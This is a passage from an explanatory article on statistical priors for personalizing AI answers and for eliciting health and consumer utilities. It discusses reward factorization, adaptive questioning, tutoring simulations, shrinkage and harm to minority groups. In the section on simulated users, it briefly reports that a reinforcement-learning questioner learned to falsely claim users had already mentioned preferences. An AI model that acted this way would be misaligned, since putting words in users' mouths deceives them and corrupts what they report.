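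The prior on z can be a simple bell curve and still represent a complicated population, because the reward model maps each value of z to a utility function, and training fits that mapping to the earlier users.

Comparisons don't fix the unit of a utility function, and in practice the scores for different values of z had very different scales. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the probability that the user would prefer the item to a randomly chosen alternative. This probability is a Borda count for a single person, and it puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1.

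The language experiments used only simulated users, each of whom cared about one of the several qualities rated in a public set of answers. With two users, one who wanted helpful answers and one who wanted honest ones, a single score for all users predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, and the new method predicted 74.7%. With four users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%.

The single score was unlikely to do well in the test with two users because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. The encoder's task was also much easier than it would be with real people, because it only had to identify which of two or four users seen in training had made the comparisons.

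### A version with learned types

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combined the encoder with reward factorisation. Their program places users in a space with 64 dimensions. The space also contains 8 or 12 "bases", Gaussian distributions that each represent a style of preference and have their own scoring function $\phi_k$. For a new user, the program works as follows:

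1. The encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A comparison that reveals little should get a large standard deviation.
2. The program multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives more weight to the more precise ones:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

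3. It measures how far the result is from each base, counting differences in both mean and standard deviation:

$$d_k = \frac{\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_u-\sigma_k\rVert^2}{64}.$$

4. It gives each base a weight proportional to $\exp(-d_k/\tau)$, where τ is a constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. These are the user's weights $w_u$.

Suppose, in one dimension, that one comparison puts the user at 1 (standard deviation 0.5) and another puts the user at 0 (standard deviation 1). The combined belief has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. If τ is 1 and there are two bases, at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, the user's weights on them are 96% and 4%.

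To predict a choice, the program also considers how much the scoring functions disagree. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which $\phi_k$ favours one answer over the other, with weighted mean m and weighted variance s². The predicted probability that the user prefers that answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-m/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\,\big)}.$$

If a user has equal weights on two bases, and the differences are 3 and −1, then m is 1 and s² is 4. The probability is 65%, whereas the ordinary logit would give 73%. The correction makes the prediction less confident but never changes the predicted choice. Its weakness is that it reduces confidence by the same amount whether equal weights mean that the user cares about both qualities or that it is unclear which one matters.

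During training, the prior is an equal mixture of all the bases. It resembles Chajewska and Koller's mixture of types, except that a user can combine several. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a standard bell curve, accuracy for new users fell by 1.3 to 3.7 points, depending on the data. But the prior affects the belief about a new user only through what the encoder learned in training. The program doesn't multiply the prior into that belief, as Bayes' rule requires, so nothing guarantees the right amount of shrinkage for someone who has made only one or two comparisons.

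### Results for new users

Lee and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. PersonalLLM has simulated users. In TL;DR, real people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in PRISM, people rated answers in their own conversations with language models. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of users who were not in the training data. The TL;DR results are for the version with 150 comparisons from each person in the training data.

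| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Earlier users | 1,000 | 20 | 623 |
| Comparisons from each new user | 9 | 50 | About 10 |
| One score for everybody | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Method of Poddar and colleagues | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Method of Lee and colleagues | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

The new method halved the errors on simulated users. On real people, it gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points over a single score, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points between repeated runs. The older variational method did worse than a single score on all three data sets. Two other personalised methods, PAL and LoRe, were within 0.6 points of the single score on real people. People's own inconsistency limits how accurate any method can be, but nobody knows what that limit is for these data.

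The simulated users suit the method unusually well. Each has a random set of weights on ten existing reward models, so their utility functions are weighted sums of shared scores, as the method assumes. In the version in the table, which Lee and colleagues call "very diverse", one of the ten models nearly always gets almost all of a user's weight. The population therefore consists of about ten types, and a typical new user is nearly identical to about a hundred earlier ones. The simulated users also make no mistakes and always choose between the best and the worst of eight answers. As with Chajewska and Koller's artificial data, success on these users shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

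Shenfeld and colleagues' method did badly even on these users. It predicted 94.4% of choices for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones, far below the single score's 90.5%. One likely reason is that its prior has a mean of zero, so the method has to learn what most people like from nine comparisons, which are too few. The single score already contains that information.

TL;DR has the opposite problem, with many comparisons from very few people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a rival method on the same data, keeps 40 annotators with about 3,750 comparisons each. That could be enough to learn each annotator's tastes in detail, but half of the annotators are held out as new users, which leaves only 20 for learning how tastes vary between people. More comparisons from those 20 would not make up for having so few people.

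The reliability of the method's probabilities may be a better measure of its value than its accuracy, because an adviser deciding whether to ask another question needs reliable probabilities at least as much as a few extra correct predictions. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points with a single score and 2.7 with the method. On TL;DR, the method reduced the gap from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training comparisons per person, but increased it slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. These figures combine new users with those from the training data.

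### Five questions for a new user

Most new users have not compared any answers, so an encoder has no input. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that asks them direct questions instead. CAPE has a list of 15 criteria for each task, such as conversational tone or formal definitions. It asks the user about five of them, predicts the user's preferences on the other ten, and passes the full profile to a language model that writes the answer. The user can rate a criterion from 1 to 5 or express no strong preference. On average, users care about only two to four criteria, so many questions reveal only that the user has no strong preference.

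CAPE learns from complete profiles of earlier users. For each criterion c, it fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the rating from whatever other ratings it has:

$$v_c \sim N\big(\mu_c^T z,\; z^T\Sigma_c z+\sigma^2\big).$$

The vector z records which criteria the user has rated and the ratings they gave. The regression weights have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that among earlier users, the rating for formal definitions falls by half a point for every extra point on conversational tone, and both average 3. If a new user rates conversational tone 1, the predicted rating for formal definitions rises to 4. With 14 other criteria, each regression has 29 coefficients, and the whole system has about 12,000.

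Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with two alternatives. One asks no questions and gives everybody the average profile. The other uses reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, which learns what to ask by trial and error. The reward comes only after the final answer, so it doesn't show which question helped. With 20 criteria to choose from, there are almost 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions.

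In the table, 0% means an answer written without any information about the user's preferences, and 100% means one written with the user's true profile.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

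Bose and colleagues emphasise that CAPE averages 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. The population average scores 75.5% with no questions asked, and beats reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects. Most of CAPE's score therefore comes from knowing what people usually want. The five questions add about 5 points, roughly a fifth of the gap between the population average and a perfect profile.

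The reinforcement learner seems to have settled on questions that suit a typical user. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered. When two users gave different answers, CAPE changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases.

Choosing the questions carefully, however, made surprisingly little difference. CAPE picks the criterion with the most uncertainty, or the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the rest. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, choosing questions at random scored only 0.01 below the best of these rules, and choosing carefully saved about one question per user. The correlations between criteria mattered much more, since without them results stayed close to the population average even as the number of questions grew. The prenatal test by Chajewska and colleagues left out such correlations.

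All of CAPE's users were simulated, including those whose profiles it learned from. A language model played each new user from a written persona, and another judged the final answers. The researchers rely on an earlier human evaluation of the benchmark, which gave evidence that its criteria were realistic and its simulated users and judge were reliable. They acknowledge that real people's preferences are noisier and can change.

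The correlations are the most doubtful part. If simulated users' preferences are more strongly correlated than real people's, so that anyone who dislikes a chatty tone also wants formal definitions, five answers will reveal less about a real user than they did about the simulated users in this test. Complete profiles are also easy to produce for simulated users, but real people would have to rate every criterion, which would require the long interviews that the method is meant to avoid.

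Simulated users can also hide faults that a person would notice. In another version of the reinforcement learning experiment, the simulated users elaborated on their answers. The program learned to start its questions by falsely claiming that the user had already mentioned some preference. The simulated users went along with these claims, so training never corrected the habit.

### Tests with real users

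It is easier to test whether a method predicts users' choices between existing answers than whether it produces better ones. Lee and colleagues tested new answers for PRISM's real users, but did not ask those users to judge them. For each prompt, GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers in different styles, and the reward model picked one. GPT-5.1 then used a written profile of the user to judge which method's pick suited them better. The personalised picks won more often than those of the other methods, but a language model's guess about what a person would like is weak evidence of what the person would have chosen.

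Shenfeld and colleagues tested their system with only 25people. After it learned a participant's weights from about ten comparisons, participants preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, though some were nearly indifferent between the two. If most participants shared some taste that the default answers didn't satisfy, answers tuned to the average participant might have won just as often. A comparison with such answers would show how much the personal weights contributed.

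*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a much larger test, with 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes and covered either food or images, and they didn't know which method they were using. The improvements seen with simulated users carried over to these participants. But the researchers gave half of them a persona to play, so only 480 expressed their own preferences. The study supports asking each user a few questions, but it doesn't separate the benefit of those questions from that of a prior learned from other people.

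## What goes wrong when people differ widely?

Suppose 90% of a population value an outcome at about 0.8 and the other 10% value it at about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. A new person answers 0.30, and the error in answers has a standard deviation of 0.20.

An adviser who fits a single Gaussian to everyone gets a mean of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The variance is 0.0025 within the groups plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.0324 between them, or 0.0349 in total. Under the updating rule for a single group, the answer then counts for 0.0349/(0.0349 + 0.04) = 47% of the estimate, and the estimate is 0.53. Only about 3 people in 10,000 have a utility between 0.43 and 0.63, but the adviser now assigns that range a probability of more than one half.

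With a two-group mixture, the adviser also works out which group the person probably belongs to. Answers from either group have a variance of 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425 around the group's mean. An answer of 0.30 is 0.5 away from the majority's mean and 0.1 away from the minority's, so a member of the minority is more likely to give it by a factor of

$$\exp\Big(\frac{0.5^2-0.1^2}{2\times 0.0425}\Big)\approx 17.$$

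A member of the minority is 17 times as likely to give this answer as a member of the majority, but the majority is nine times as large. The odds that the person is in the minority are therefore 17 to 9, a probability of 65%. If the person gives the same answer again and the errors are independent, the average of the two answers has an error variance of 0.02 instead of 0.04. The factor of 17 then rises to 207, and the probability rises to 96%.

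The mean of the mixture belief is 0.40 after one answer and 0.23 after two, while the single Gaussian gives 0.53 and 0.46. Nobody has a utility of 0.40 either, and a recommendation after one answer would still depend only on that mean. But an adviser using the mixture knows the utility is near either 0.2 or 0.8, and that one more question will probably show which.

### Better on average, worse for the minority

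The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) of estimates based on one answer.

| | The answer alone | Single Gaussian | Two-group mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Minority | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

A researcher who reported only the first row would call both priors a success, but for the minority both are worse than no prior. This is negative transfer, which occurs when using other people's data gives a worse result for a new person than ignoring it.

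This happens even with the mixture, which matches this population exactly. The correct prior minimises the average error over everyone, so it can increase a small group's error if it reduces a large group's error enough. With a second answer from each person, the mixture's error for the minority falls to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 from averaging their two answers alone. The single Gaussian's error for them is still 0.22.

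Such losses are hard to check for in real people because nobody observes their true utilities. Baseball poses a similar problem, but later results come close to revealing the truth. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) uses a well-known dataset on 18 players from the 1970 season. The task is to predict each player's batting average (the share of his turns at bat that produce a hit) for the rest of the season from his first 45 turns.

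If we predict the group's average of 0.265 for every player, the typical error is 0.037, compared with 0.065 if we use each player's own early average. The group's average is closer for 14 of the 18 players, but not for Roberto Clemente, the best of them. He started at 0.400 and batted 0.346 for the rest of the season, so his early average was off by 0.054 and the group's by 0.081.

Shrinkage, which combines the two averages, predicted 0.290 for him. Pericchi and Perez call this a very poor prediction, although its error of 0.056 is hardly larger than the error from using his own average. They also object more generally that the usual formula moves everyone the same fraction of the way towards the mean, so people further from the mean get larger corrections, even when the distance is a sign that they really are different.

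### Four ways a prior can mislead

If a prior is too narrow, people's own answers count for too little. The ranges that Arcanjo and colleagues got from a language model were too narrow in this way. The adviser in the opening example would have the same problem if the records came only from the majority.

A prior can also have the right width but the wrong shape. The single Gaussian in the example has the correct mean and standard deviation, but it wrongly implies that 0.5 is a common value, and it would do so even if the analyst interviewed a million people.

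Small groups may be missing from the records. A sample of 51 people, the size of the prenatal database, has a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 300. A group that makes up 10% of the population would have only about five people in a sample of 51, too few to learn how its members differ from one another.

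Finally, people may share no tastes that help predict the next person's. A perfectly estimated distribution would then be very broad and do no harm. But every finite sample contains chance patterns, and a flexible model may treat them as tastes the next person is likely to share.

### An experiment with tutoring styles

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies these problems with a simulated tutoring service. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. The program answers each question in two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a series of leading questions, and the student chooses between the two answers. The program starts with no data, so it can learn about the population only from the choices of earlier students.

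A language model simulates each student by reading a written profile and predicting which answer that student would prefer. One profile describes a history graduate who learns by being asked what an idea means. Another describes an engineer with a deadline who wants one sentence of explanation and one number. Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74.0% of the time and the other's 73.0% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time.

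The measure of success is regret, which adds up how much less utility each of the two answers shown gives the student than the best one available. Some regret is unavoidable because the program must always show two different styles. The table gives the share of avoidable regret that each method removed, compared with picking styles at random.

Puech and colleagues designed their method, CODuel, using one set of eight profiles. They then tested it on new topics with three new groups of 350 students. The first group used eight new profiles. In the second, each student had a different combination of seven traits, such as preferred length and tone. In the third, each student also had two quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

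| | Eight new profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Learning a population mean (Meta-TS) | 23% | 34% | 35% |
| Learning a population mean (HierTS) | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Meta-TS and HierTS assume that students' preferences follow a Gaussian around a population mean, and they learn only the mean. On the eight new profiles, they did worse than a program that ignored earlier students, but better on the other two groups.

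A likely reason is how much the students had in common. Among the eight new profiles, shared style preferences accounted for 7% of the variation in preferences, and differences between profiles accounted for 50%. In the other two groups, shared preferences accounted for 13% and differences for 30% to 35%.

Puech and colleagues repeated the test with a different language model simulating the students. On the eight profiles, the two mean-only methods again did worse than learning each student alone, by a much wider margin (18% and 20%, against 42%). This time they also did worse on the students with quirks (27% and 29%, against 40%), but they remained slightly better on the combined traits.

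The population mean may not cause all of this loss. Meta-TS and HierTS choose styles partly at random to explore, while the program that learns each student alone always shows the two styles it currently rates highest. When Puech and colleagues added a similar random rule to CODuel, its avoidable regret rose by 22% on the students they had used to design it. They also tried many settings for the assumed spread between students. On the eight new profiles, the mean-only methods still did worse than learning alone, even with the best setting chosen after seeing the results.

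CODuel learns a mixture of up to 16 Gaussians from completed sessions and uses it as the prior for the next student. Compared with learning about each student separately, this reduced avoidable regret by 14% to 16% over the first quarter of the students and, as more sessions accumulated, by 27% to 31% over the last quarter.

The average of 48% on the new profiles hides a wide range, from 29% for a student retaking the course to 61% for the history graduate. CoLSTIM, the best rival method on these profiles, learns about each student separately. CODuel beat it on all eight profiles, by only 4 points for the student retaking the course but by 23 for an adult returning to study. Each profile's figure is an average over about 44 simulated students, so CODuel may still have done worse than CoLSTIM for some individuals.

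### Distinct groups or spread?

To find out which parts of the learned population mattered, Puech and colleagues changed one part of CODuel at a time:

| Change to the prior | Eight new profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned population | +30.9% | +28.9% | +30.7% |
| One group with almost no spread | +30.0% | +9.4% | +11.8% |
| One Gaussian with its spread learned | +7.0% | −2.2% | −2.4% |

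The figures are changes in avoidable regret, so a plus sign means a worse result. On the students used for design, the single Gaussian and the mixture nearly tied. Learning how much students differ therefore mattered more than sorting them into groups. The mixture helped where there really were eight kinds of student, but hurt slightly where each student was a different combination of traits.

The single Gaussian did badly in the opening example because that person had given only one or two answers. After 24 answers, the same Gaussian would give someone with a utility of 0.2 an estimate averaging 0.22, because the person's own answers would count for 95% of it. A student's answers reveal less, because each is a choice between two teaching styles instead of a number, and there are seven weights to estimate instead of one utility. Even so, the shape of the prior should matter most in short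 interviews, which are the reason for having a prior.

### Leaving room for people unlike any seen

CODuel's prior always includes a broad component that doesn't depend on earlier students:

$$\lambda_n\,N(0,v_0 I) + (1-\lambda_n)\sum_k \pi_k\,N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k), \qquad \lambda_n \ge \frac{20}{20+n}.$$

Here n is the number of completed sessions. The broad component has at least 71% of the weight after 8 students, 17% after 100 and 5% after 350. It matters less as more people use the program, because the next person is then less likely to be unlike all the previous ones.

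Suppose the records in the opening example contain nobody from the minority. The adviser gives 95% of the weight to the majority and 5% to a broad Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An answer of 0.30 raises the probability of the broad component from 5% to 33%, and a second answer of 0.30 raises it to 84%. The estimate is then 0.40, compared with 0.74 without the broad component.

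The component does little harm for ordinary people. If the first answer is 0.80, the component's probability falls to 2%. In the tutoring tests, changing the constant from 20 to 5 made no clear difference, and changing it to 50 lowered scores by at most one percentage point.

However, a broad component contains no information about the missing group. It lets an unusual person's own answers count, but only after enough of them have contradicted the rest of the prior, so someone who gets a recommendation after one question will hardly benefit.

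### Using the prior only while it predicts better

CODuel also checks whether the learned population is useful. Before each choice, it makes one prediction with the population prior and one from the current student's choices alone. After the session, it adds up the difference:

$$\ell_i = \sum_t \log\frac{P_{\text{population}}(y_{it})}{P_{\text{alone}}(y_{it})}.$$

A positive total means that the population prior predicted this student better. The program uses the prior for the next student only if it has completed at least eight sessions and the average of these totals is more than half a standard error above zero. It repeats the check after every session, so it can later stop using the prior.

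Puech and colleagues tested the check on a numerical simulation in which students' preferences were random and had nothing in common. CODuel had 13% more avoidable regret than a program that learned each student alone when it ran without the check, and there was no detectable difference when it ran with it. The rival methods that share data between students had 48% to 207% more. The program that learned alone had an advantage in this test because its starting belief matched the distribution used to generate the students, so other students' data could only make the estimates worse.

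Another test used the tutoring data but shuffled the names of the teaching styles separately for each student. CODuel then performed within about 1% of learning alone, with or without the check. On the students with combined traits, removing the check reduced regret by 1.5%. The check therefore slightly increases regret when the prior is good and helps a lot only when people share very little. The first eight students also get no help from one another.

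The main weakness of the check is that it averages over students, so it can detect a prior that is bad for the population as a whole but not one that is bad for a minority. Suppose the prior raises the total for nine students by 1 each and lowers the tenth student's by 3. The average change is 0.6, well above half a standard error (0.2), so the program keeps using the prior, including for future students like the tenth.

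### Asking unusual people more questions

Chajewska and Koller suggested using the population distribution to detect outliers, people whose utility functions are very unlikely under it. The interviewer would ask these people further questions to check whether fatigue or a misunderstanding had distorted their answers. They also recommended asking everyone a few redundant questions to check whether the answers match what the fitted function predicts, but they did not test either idea.

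For a Gaussian prior, one way to measure how unusual a set of answers y is would be

$$D^2 = (y-\mu)^T S^{-1}(y-\mu),$$

where μ contains the expected answers and S their covariance, including the error. This can detect combinations that are odd even though no single answer is. Suppose answers about two outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, and someone is one standard deviation above the mean on one and one below it on the other. Each answer is quite ordinary, but D² is 20, and only about one person in 22,000 would have a value that high.

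The measure depends on how well the prior fits the population. In the opening example, the single Gaussian leads the adviser to expect answers around 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.27. An answer of 0.30 is only 1.6 standard deviations away, so a rule that flags anything beyond two would miss it. The minority's answers widen the Gaussian so much that members of the minority no longer stand out. The measure also depends on the correlations, which can't be estimated reliably from a database as small as the prenatal one.

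False alarms can make the interviewer repeat many questions unnecessarily. If the interviewer checks 22 independent answers one by one and flags any beyond two standard deviations, 64% of ordinary people will have at least one answer flagged. A single test of all the answers avoids this, but doesn't show which ones to ask about again.

The interviewer also can't tell from a flag whether the answer is a mistake or a rare preference. Repeating the question helps if the errors are independent, as the second answer of 0.30 did in the example, but not if the person misunderstood the question in the same way both times. People with unusual values get most of the extra questions, and may take them as a hint that they should change their answers.

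### Heavier tails

Another remedy is to replace the Gaussian with a distribution that makes extreme values more likely. Pericchi and Perez point out that widening the Gaussian is not enough, because it reduces shrinkage by the same proportion for everyone, including the ordinary people whom shrinkage helps.

They compare the normal distribution with two alternatives that have the same quartiles but heavier tails, the double exponential and the Cauchy. The table shows how far each prior pulls an answer towards the population mean. Distances are in multiples of the answer's standard error, and the normal prior has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale.

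| Distance of the answer from the mean | Normal | Double exponential | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

When a person's answer is close to the mean, the normal, double exponential and Cauchy priors have nearly the same effect. As the answer gets further from the mean, the normal prior pulls the estimate back towards the mean by a growing amount, the double exponential by an amount that levels off, and the Cauchy by an amount that shrinks until the estimate is almost the same as the person's answer.

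Efron and Morris had earlier noted that the usual Bayesian estimate does badly for anyone far from the prior mean, and they proposed limiting how far the estimate can move from the person's own data. They said such limits protect individuals while giving up only a small fraction of the total improvement from shrinkage.

Pericchi and Perez report that their heavy-tailed models predicted the 18 baseball players better overall than the standard shrinkage estimator. The heavy-tailed models' 80% prediction intervals also included Clemente's later average, which fell outside the normal model's intervals. But this is one small data set, known for its exceptional player, so it is weak evidence of how often heavier tails would help elsewhere.

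Heavy-tailed priors protect less against mistakes. If someone misreads a question and gives an answer 10 standard errors from the mean, a normal prior moves the estimate halfway back to the mean, while a Cauchy prior moves it only 2% of the way. An adviser who chooses heavy tails assumes that very unusual answers come from unusual people more often than from careless ones. The calculations also take more work, because the simple updating formula for normal distributions no longer applies.

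Heavier tails can also express a judgement about whose errors matter. If the adviser gives the squared error for a person with utility u a weight of w(u), the best estimate after an answer y is

$$\hat u = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w(u)\,u\mid y]}{\mathbb{E}[w(u)\mid y]}.$$

Pericchi and Perez show that a Gaussian prior with suitable extra weight on errors far from the mean gives exactly the same estimates as a Cauchy prior with equal weights. An adviser who gives those errors extra weight may therefore prefer a heavy-tailed prior even if the population is Gaussian.

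The same formula applies to the two groups in the opening example. If the adviser counts the minority's squared errors nine times, the estimates are the same as if the groups were equally large. Compared with the correct mixture, this raises the majority's typical error after one answer from 0.08 to 0.14 and lowers the minority's from 0.24 to 0.14. Without a prior, the error would be 0.20 for both groups, so using the prior no longer harms the minority.

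### What a guarantee would require

None of these safeguards guarantees that a new person will be better off, and Puech and colleagues say explicitly that they offer no such guarantee for CODuel. The reason is easiest to see with one utility. Suppose the adviser moves an answer with error variance σ² a fraction w of the way towards a fixed centre. For a person at distance D from that centre, the mean squared error is

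$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2D^2,$$

which is smaller than σ² only if w < 2σ²/(σ² + D²). Whatever fraction the adviser chooses, someone far enough from the centre will lose. A guarantee for everyone therefore requires a limit on how far from the centre anyone can be.

Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, prove guarantees of this kind for a retail chain, with stores in place of people. They fit a logit model of customers' choices at each store and shrink its coefficients towards an estimate from the other stores. They assume that every store's true coefficients lie within a distance Δ of a common centre. Under conditions that depend on Δ and on how much data the store has, they prove that shrinkage is better than using the store's own data alone. The more the stores differ, or the more data a store has, the less it should borrow from the others.

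Such a guarantee can remove much of the prior's benefit. In the opening example, a member of the minority with a utility of 0.2 is 0.54 from the population mean. The prior increases this person's typical error unless w is below 0.24, but the single Gaussian uses 0.53. Setting w to 0.12 minimises this person's error. It reduces the typical error from 0.20 to 0.19 for the minority and to 0.18 for the majority, who lose most of the benefit that the prior would otherwise bring them. The adviser also has to know Δ, and records that miss a small group will make Δ look smaller than it is.

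Bekci and colleagues tested their shrinkage method on several hundred stores of a European clothing retailer. They ranked products with each model and measured the share of a store's later revenue that came from the top-ranked products. Shrinkage raised that share by an average of 2.6 percentage points over separate models for each store and by 3.1 points over a single model for all stores. It beat each alternative in more than 80% of the combinations of product category, store and week, but did no better than that alternative in the rest.

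## What if the new person comes from a different population?

Chajewska and Koller treat every person as an independent draw from one population distribution. This assumption fails when the people on file differ systematically from the person the adviser is helping, and adding more records from the same group doesn't fix it. A million records from long-term patients would give a very precise estimate of what long-term patients prefer, but that estimate could still be wrong for other patients.

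### How records come to misrepresent people

The prenatal estimates used only the 51 women, out of 70 from one clinic, who finished the interview. Suppose those 51 gave some outcome an average utility of 0.80 and the other 19 would have given it 0.60. The mean for all 70 would be about 0.75, but the estimate would be 0.80.

Online surveys lose people too. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) paid 330 members of a German online panel to state personal utility functions and invited them to do it again two weeks later. Of these, 257 came back, and 220 were left after the researchers removed people with several illogical answers and records they couldn't match. All 330 had already volunteered for a survey panel, and the third missing from the final sample may have been busier, sicker or more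 confused by the questions than those who remained.

Sometimes studies recruit only people who are doing well. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* reports that members of the British public valued life with a progressing sarcoma, a type of cancer, at 0.30, while the figure for patients in an earlier trial was 0.56. That trial recruited only patients who had responded well to chemotherapy. Its figure also came from EQ-5D scores, so it may reflect how well those patients were rather than how they valued their condition.

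Company records overrepresent satisfied customers because dissatisfied customers tend to leave. Suppose half of a shop's new customers are thrifty, and after a year 20% of the thrifty customers and 80% of the others still shop there. Only one in five of the remaining customers is then thrifty. If the shop uses the remaining customers' records as a prior for the next newcomer, it will expect someone much less sensitive to price than the average newcomer.

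### A biased mean, one answer at a time

Suppose a clinic's long-term patients value life with some condition at 0.80 on average, while newly diagnosed patients value it at 0.60. Utilities in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.20, and so does the error in each answer. An operation is worthwhile for anyone whose utility is below 0.65. Helen, a newly diagnosed patient whose true utility is 0.60, should have it.

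With these numbers, the prior mean has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the estimate after n answers. The table shows how often the adviser would wrongly tell Helen to skip the operation.

| Answers | Average estimate, clinic's prior | Wrong advice, clinic's prior | Wrong advice, her answers alone | Wrong advice, correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 69% | 40% | 31% |
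| 2 | 0.67 | 57% | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 45% | 31% | 27% |
| 9 | 0.62 | 31% | 23% | 20% |

The bias in the estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.02 over nine answers, so it would hardly matter in a long interview. But after only one or two answers, the bias determines the advice more than half the time.

The clinic's prior still makes Helen's estimate more accurate. After one answer, the typical error is 0.14 with that prior and 0.20 without any prior. The advice gets worse anyway because the prior always pushes the estimate in the same direction, across the threshold. Measuring only the size of the errors would not reveal this.

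More generally, if the new population's mean differs from the old one by b, and the spread is the same in both, the old prior reduces the average squared error for the new population as long as

$$b^2 < \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

As before, τ is the standard deviation between people, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in each answer. For a single answer, the right-hand side is the variance of stated utilities, so borrowed records help on average unless the two populations' means differ by more than one standard deviation of stated utilities.

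### Living with a condition and imagining it

The best-studied difference of this kind is between people who have a condition and people who only imagine having it. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) pooled 30 studies that had collected values from both patients and other people. Patients gave higher values, by 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.04 with the visual analogue scale. The standard gamble showed no detectable difference, probably because dislike of risk pushes everyone's answers towards the top of the scale.

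In the time trade-off studies, the gap between patients' and the public's valuations was 0.24 when patients valued their own health and 0.02 when both groups valued a written description. But the 0.24 figure comes from three comparisons, and Peeters declines to draw conclusions from it. A patient's own health may also be better than the description the public read.

Evidence is mixed on whether patients and the public value described health states differently. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) found no significant differences in an earlier pooled analysis, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, cites a review in which patients gave lower time trade-off values than the public for hypothetical states. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011),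 in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the reported gaps come from the measurement methods.

The gap is 0.20 standard deviations of stated values over all the studies and 0.67 where patients valued their own health. Both are below one, so by the inequality above, a prior learned from either patients or people without the condition should still reduce the average error for the other group, if the spreads are similar. Helen's case shows why a lower average error isn't enough. The gap between her group and the clinic's patients is 0.71 on the same scale, which is also below one.

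Patients may value a condition more highly because they have adapted to it. They learn new skills or take up other activities and goals, while people who only read a description tend to think about what they would lose. Former patients may not value the condition as highly, though. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that makes the bowel empty into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed it for 100 of them. These former patients gave much lower values than current patients, and about the same as 567 members of the public. The researchers suggest that former patients don't remember how they felt and rely instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. Alternatively, people who expected a reversal may never have adapted as fully.

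Either way, a record that shows only whether someone has ever had a condition is a poor guide to which group's values they share. It should also show whether they have it now and how long they have had it.

### Whose values should a health system use?

Health systems compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, so they have to decide whose utilities to count. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 a year and restores full health. If patients rate the untreated condition at 0.80, the treatment costs $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year. If the public rates it at 0.60, the figure is $25,000. Using the patients' higher ratings therefore makes their treatment look less cost-effective.

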